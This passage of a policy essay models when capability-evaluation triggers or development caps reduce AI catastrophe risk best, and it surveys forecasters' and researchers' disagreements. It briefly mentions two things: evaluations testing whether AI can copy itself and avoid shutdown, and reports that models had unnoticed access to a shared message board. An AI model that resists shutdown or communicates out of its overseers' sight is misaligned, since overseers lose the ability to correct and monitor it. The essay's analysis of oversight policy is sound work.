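The numbers in the following settings are invented. The chance of catastrophe is 5% and the harm is 1,000 units, so the expected harm is 50 units. The cap has a 90% chance of working once it is in force.

| Setting | d × r | q × e | Harm that triggers prevent | Harm that the cap prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good triggers (d = 0.8, r = 0.7), cap unlikely (q = 0.3) | 0.56 | 0.27 | 28 | 13.5 |
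| Good triggers, cap certain (q = 1) | 0.56 | 0.90 | 28 | 45 |
| Weak triggers, cap unlikely (q = 0.3) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 10 | 13.5 |

In the last setting, the two policies are so close that which is better depends on their costs. If the triggers cost 1 unit and the cap would cost 10, the cap has the higher net benefit, at 10.5 units against 9. If the cap would cost 20, its net benefit falls to 7.5, which is lower than that of the triggers.

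The first two settings differ only in q. A legislator with the deciding vote on a cap can treat q as 1, while a campaigner has to use the actual chance of success. Some people who seem to disagree about caps are answering different questions. In 2023, while he was promoting if-then commitments, Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. Paul Christiano, who founded the research center that METR grew out of, wrote similarly that year in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a lasting, well-enforced global pause could reduce risk significantly further, but that governments were unlikely to adopt one without much clearer evidence of danger. MIRI could agree with both of them about the best policy and still disagree about which policy to campaign for.

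In the formula, p and L affect only whether preventing harm is worth the cost, not which policy prevents more of it. Two people who both consider the costs trivial could put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 50% and still have no reason to choose different policies.

### Which numbers each side disputes

Triggers based on capability evaluations can be weak because tests miss dangers or because people don't act on the results. If tests catch 25% of dangers and people act on 80% of those, 20% of dangers lead to action. The result is the same if tests catch 80% and people act on 25% of those. Better tests would do more good in the first case, and binding laws would do more good in the second.

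MIRI's researchers mainly dispute d, because they doubt that tests can rule out dangerous abilities or reliably give early warning. Barnett and Thiergart still recommend "conservative red lines" as triggers, set well below the level that would make sense if tests were reliable, and a halt whenever a model crosses one. Lower thresholds would raise d, but they would also raise F by causing more false alarms. Barnett and Thiergart also worry about r, because they expect strong pressure after an alarming result to find a quick, incomplete fix or to argue that the science is too new to justify stopping.

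MIRI also thinks a cap would have to meet demanding conditions to work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a long moratorium may be the only way to gain enough time to solve the critical safety problems. A short national pause could take advantage of most frontier development being in the United States, but a longer one would need global enforcement. A national cap might therefore be easier to adopt but less likely to work, so estimates of q and e should assume the same cap.

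The ControlAI adviser thinks that outside evaluations have almost no chance of leading to restrictions, and that evaluations make stricter laws less likely by drawing people and money away from campaigns for them. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra show that a company's own tests can lead to restrictions, but one company following its own policy is weak evidence of what others would do.

Karnofsky and Leicht care most about q, because both worry that heavy-handed safety rules would provoke a political backlash. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky predicted that if Anthropic paused alone and tried to raise the alarm, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and encourage its competitors. He wrote that some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He doesn't think the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer to slow down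 if the others did.

He wrote that in February 2026, and q has probably risen since. In July, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Later that month, AI company employees published their letter about slowing down, with signers including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). But the signers asked only for preparations, which are much easier to support than a cap that takes effect now.

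Opponents of regulation tend to think that p is low and that C and F are high. An article in Lawfare, for instance, criticizes policymakers for rushing to regulate AI. Many AI experts share part of this view. In a survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. But 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks, so at least a fifth held both opinions. Only 17% thought that safety work slows progress, which suggests that most would put F fairly low, although safety work inside a company may cost less than complying with a law.

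Critics who focus on present harms dispute which harms should be counted. A test for weapons skills can't detect discrimination or damage to users' mental health, and a compute cap would do little to reduce them. Someone who thinks these should make up most of the harm counted would conclude that the money for dangerous capability evaluations should be spent elsewhere.

### What people have said would change their minds

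The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the most systematic attempt to find cruxes, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 studying and debating the subject. By the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the typical skeptic at 0.12%. If L stays at 1,000 units, the expected harm is 200 units by the first estimate and 1.2 by the second. If triggers cost 1 unit and a cap costs 10, neither policy would be worthwhile by the skeptics' estimate, even if governments were certain to adopt the cap.

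A lower estimate of the probability of catastrophe didn't always mean less concern. One participant thought that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as for a 25% chance, because both were far too high. That person disputes the probability but would put the loss so high that the difference hardly matters.

One of the strongest cruxes the participants found was whether a dangerous capability evaluation by METR or a similar group would show by 2030 that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would move them. The worried group would become less worried if years of progress passed without one. Even so, the participants expected the answer to narrow the typical gap between the two sides only from 22.7 percentage points to about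 21.5. This is less surprising than it sounds, because people who expected a single question to settle their dispute would already disagree less. But it means that better tests alone are unlikely to bring the two sides' probability estimates together.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once publicly predicted a substantial chance that the company's commitments would at some point force it to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026, after Anthropic had dropped its pledge, the market's estimate was about 0%. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reports that Hubinger now thinks people should put less weight on the theory behind such policies.

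In the same essay, Mowshowitz predicts that Anthropic will use its competitors' behavior as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of the risk. He promises to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever pauses "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model might qualify, but readers can reasonably disagree because Mowshowitz didn't say how long a pause would have to last or how much money it would have to cost. Karnofsky has been less open about what would change his mind. He has written a list of situations in which he would want Anthropic to pause by itself, but as of February he hadn't published it.

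Critics and defenders sometimes mean different things by a successful response. In 2023, Christiano estimated that good policies of this kind could reduce risk tenfold if developers carried them out, which would mean a d × r of 0.9 in the model. A commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* called the figure wild, arguing that even perfect evaluations would probably lead to a pause of a few years at most. The commenter thought that the outcome depends largely on how hard it is to align AI, and that a few years of extra work might not be enough. The commenter was disputing whether stopping would solve the problem, not whether tests would detect danger or developers would stop.

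In 2026, incidents did more to change the minds of AI executives than any test score. In June, Amodei wrote that much stricter regulation might be needed if AI became more of a threat, according to Axios. By September, after the Hugging Face break-in, he was calling for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and later said developers might have to pace their work so that society could prepare. Details that came out afterward alarmed others too. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), writes that OpenAI had spent months training models with access to what was effectively a shared message board, and had noticed only after the break-in.

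### What the model leaves out

A government can use both triggers and a cap, in which case harm gets through only when both fail. If they fail independently, that happens 44% × 73%, or about 32%, of the time in the first setting, so together they prevent about 34 of the 50 units, compared with 28 for triggers alone. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because a government that ignored test results might also enforce a cap badly.

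The two approaches can also be combined in one rule. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose that a developer pause certain work whenever its model fails a set of dangerous capability evaluations. Other developers would then hear about the result and pause related work too, until they had studied the danger and taken precautions. This would answer Karnofsky's worry that rivals take advantage of a company that pauses alone, but only if rivals kept to the agreement.

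Testing can also change q, the chance of a cap. Barnett and Thiergart note that an alarming result can build support for restrictions. Cotra thinks lasting safety will probably require technical standards enforced across the industry and internationally, and that developing them requires far more published evidence. In the third setting, triggers and a cap together prevent 20.8 units of harm. If testing raised q from 30% to 40%, they would prevent 24.4.

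If test results create unearned trust, q falls instead. In the third setting, a cap alone prevents 13.5 units. Leaving costs aside, adding weak triggers would do more harm than good only if it cut the chance of a cap from 30% to below about 10%. If the chance would otherwise be 60%, a drop below 47% would be enough. The ControlAI adviser's argument is therefore strongest when triggers are weak and a cap is within reach. In the first setting, triggers would prevent more harm than the cap alone even if they eliminated any chance of a cap.

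The model also treats e as fixed, although a cap that only delays dangerous AI is useful only if people use the extra time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. The government promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than 12 months, so that a rival can't catch up.

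In Gan's main scenario, which takes many of its numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, safety research has to halve the risk from the final model almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so all of them take about 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay extends that to 30 months. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the halvings would take about 34 months, and the government couldn't keep both promises.

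One plan that can work is to put all computing power into safety research first and develop more capable models later. Because computing power keeps growing, a developer that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for the plan to succeed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is.
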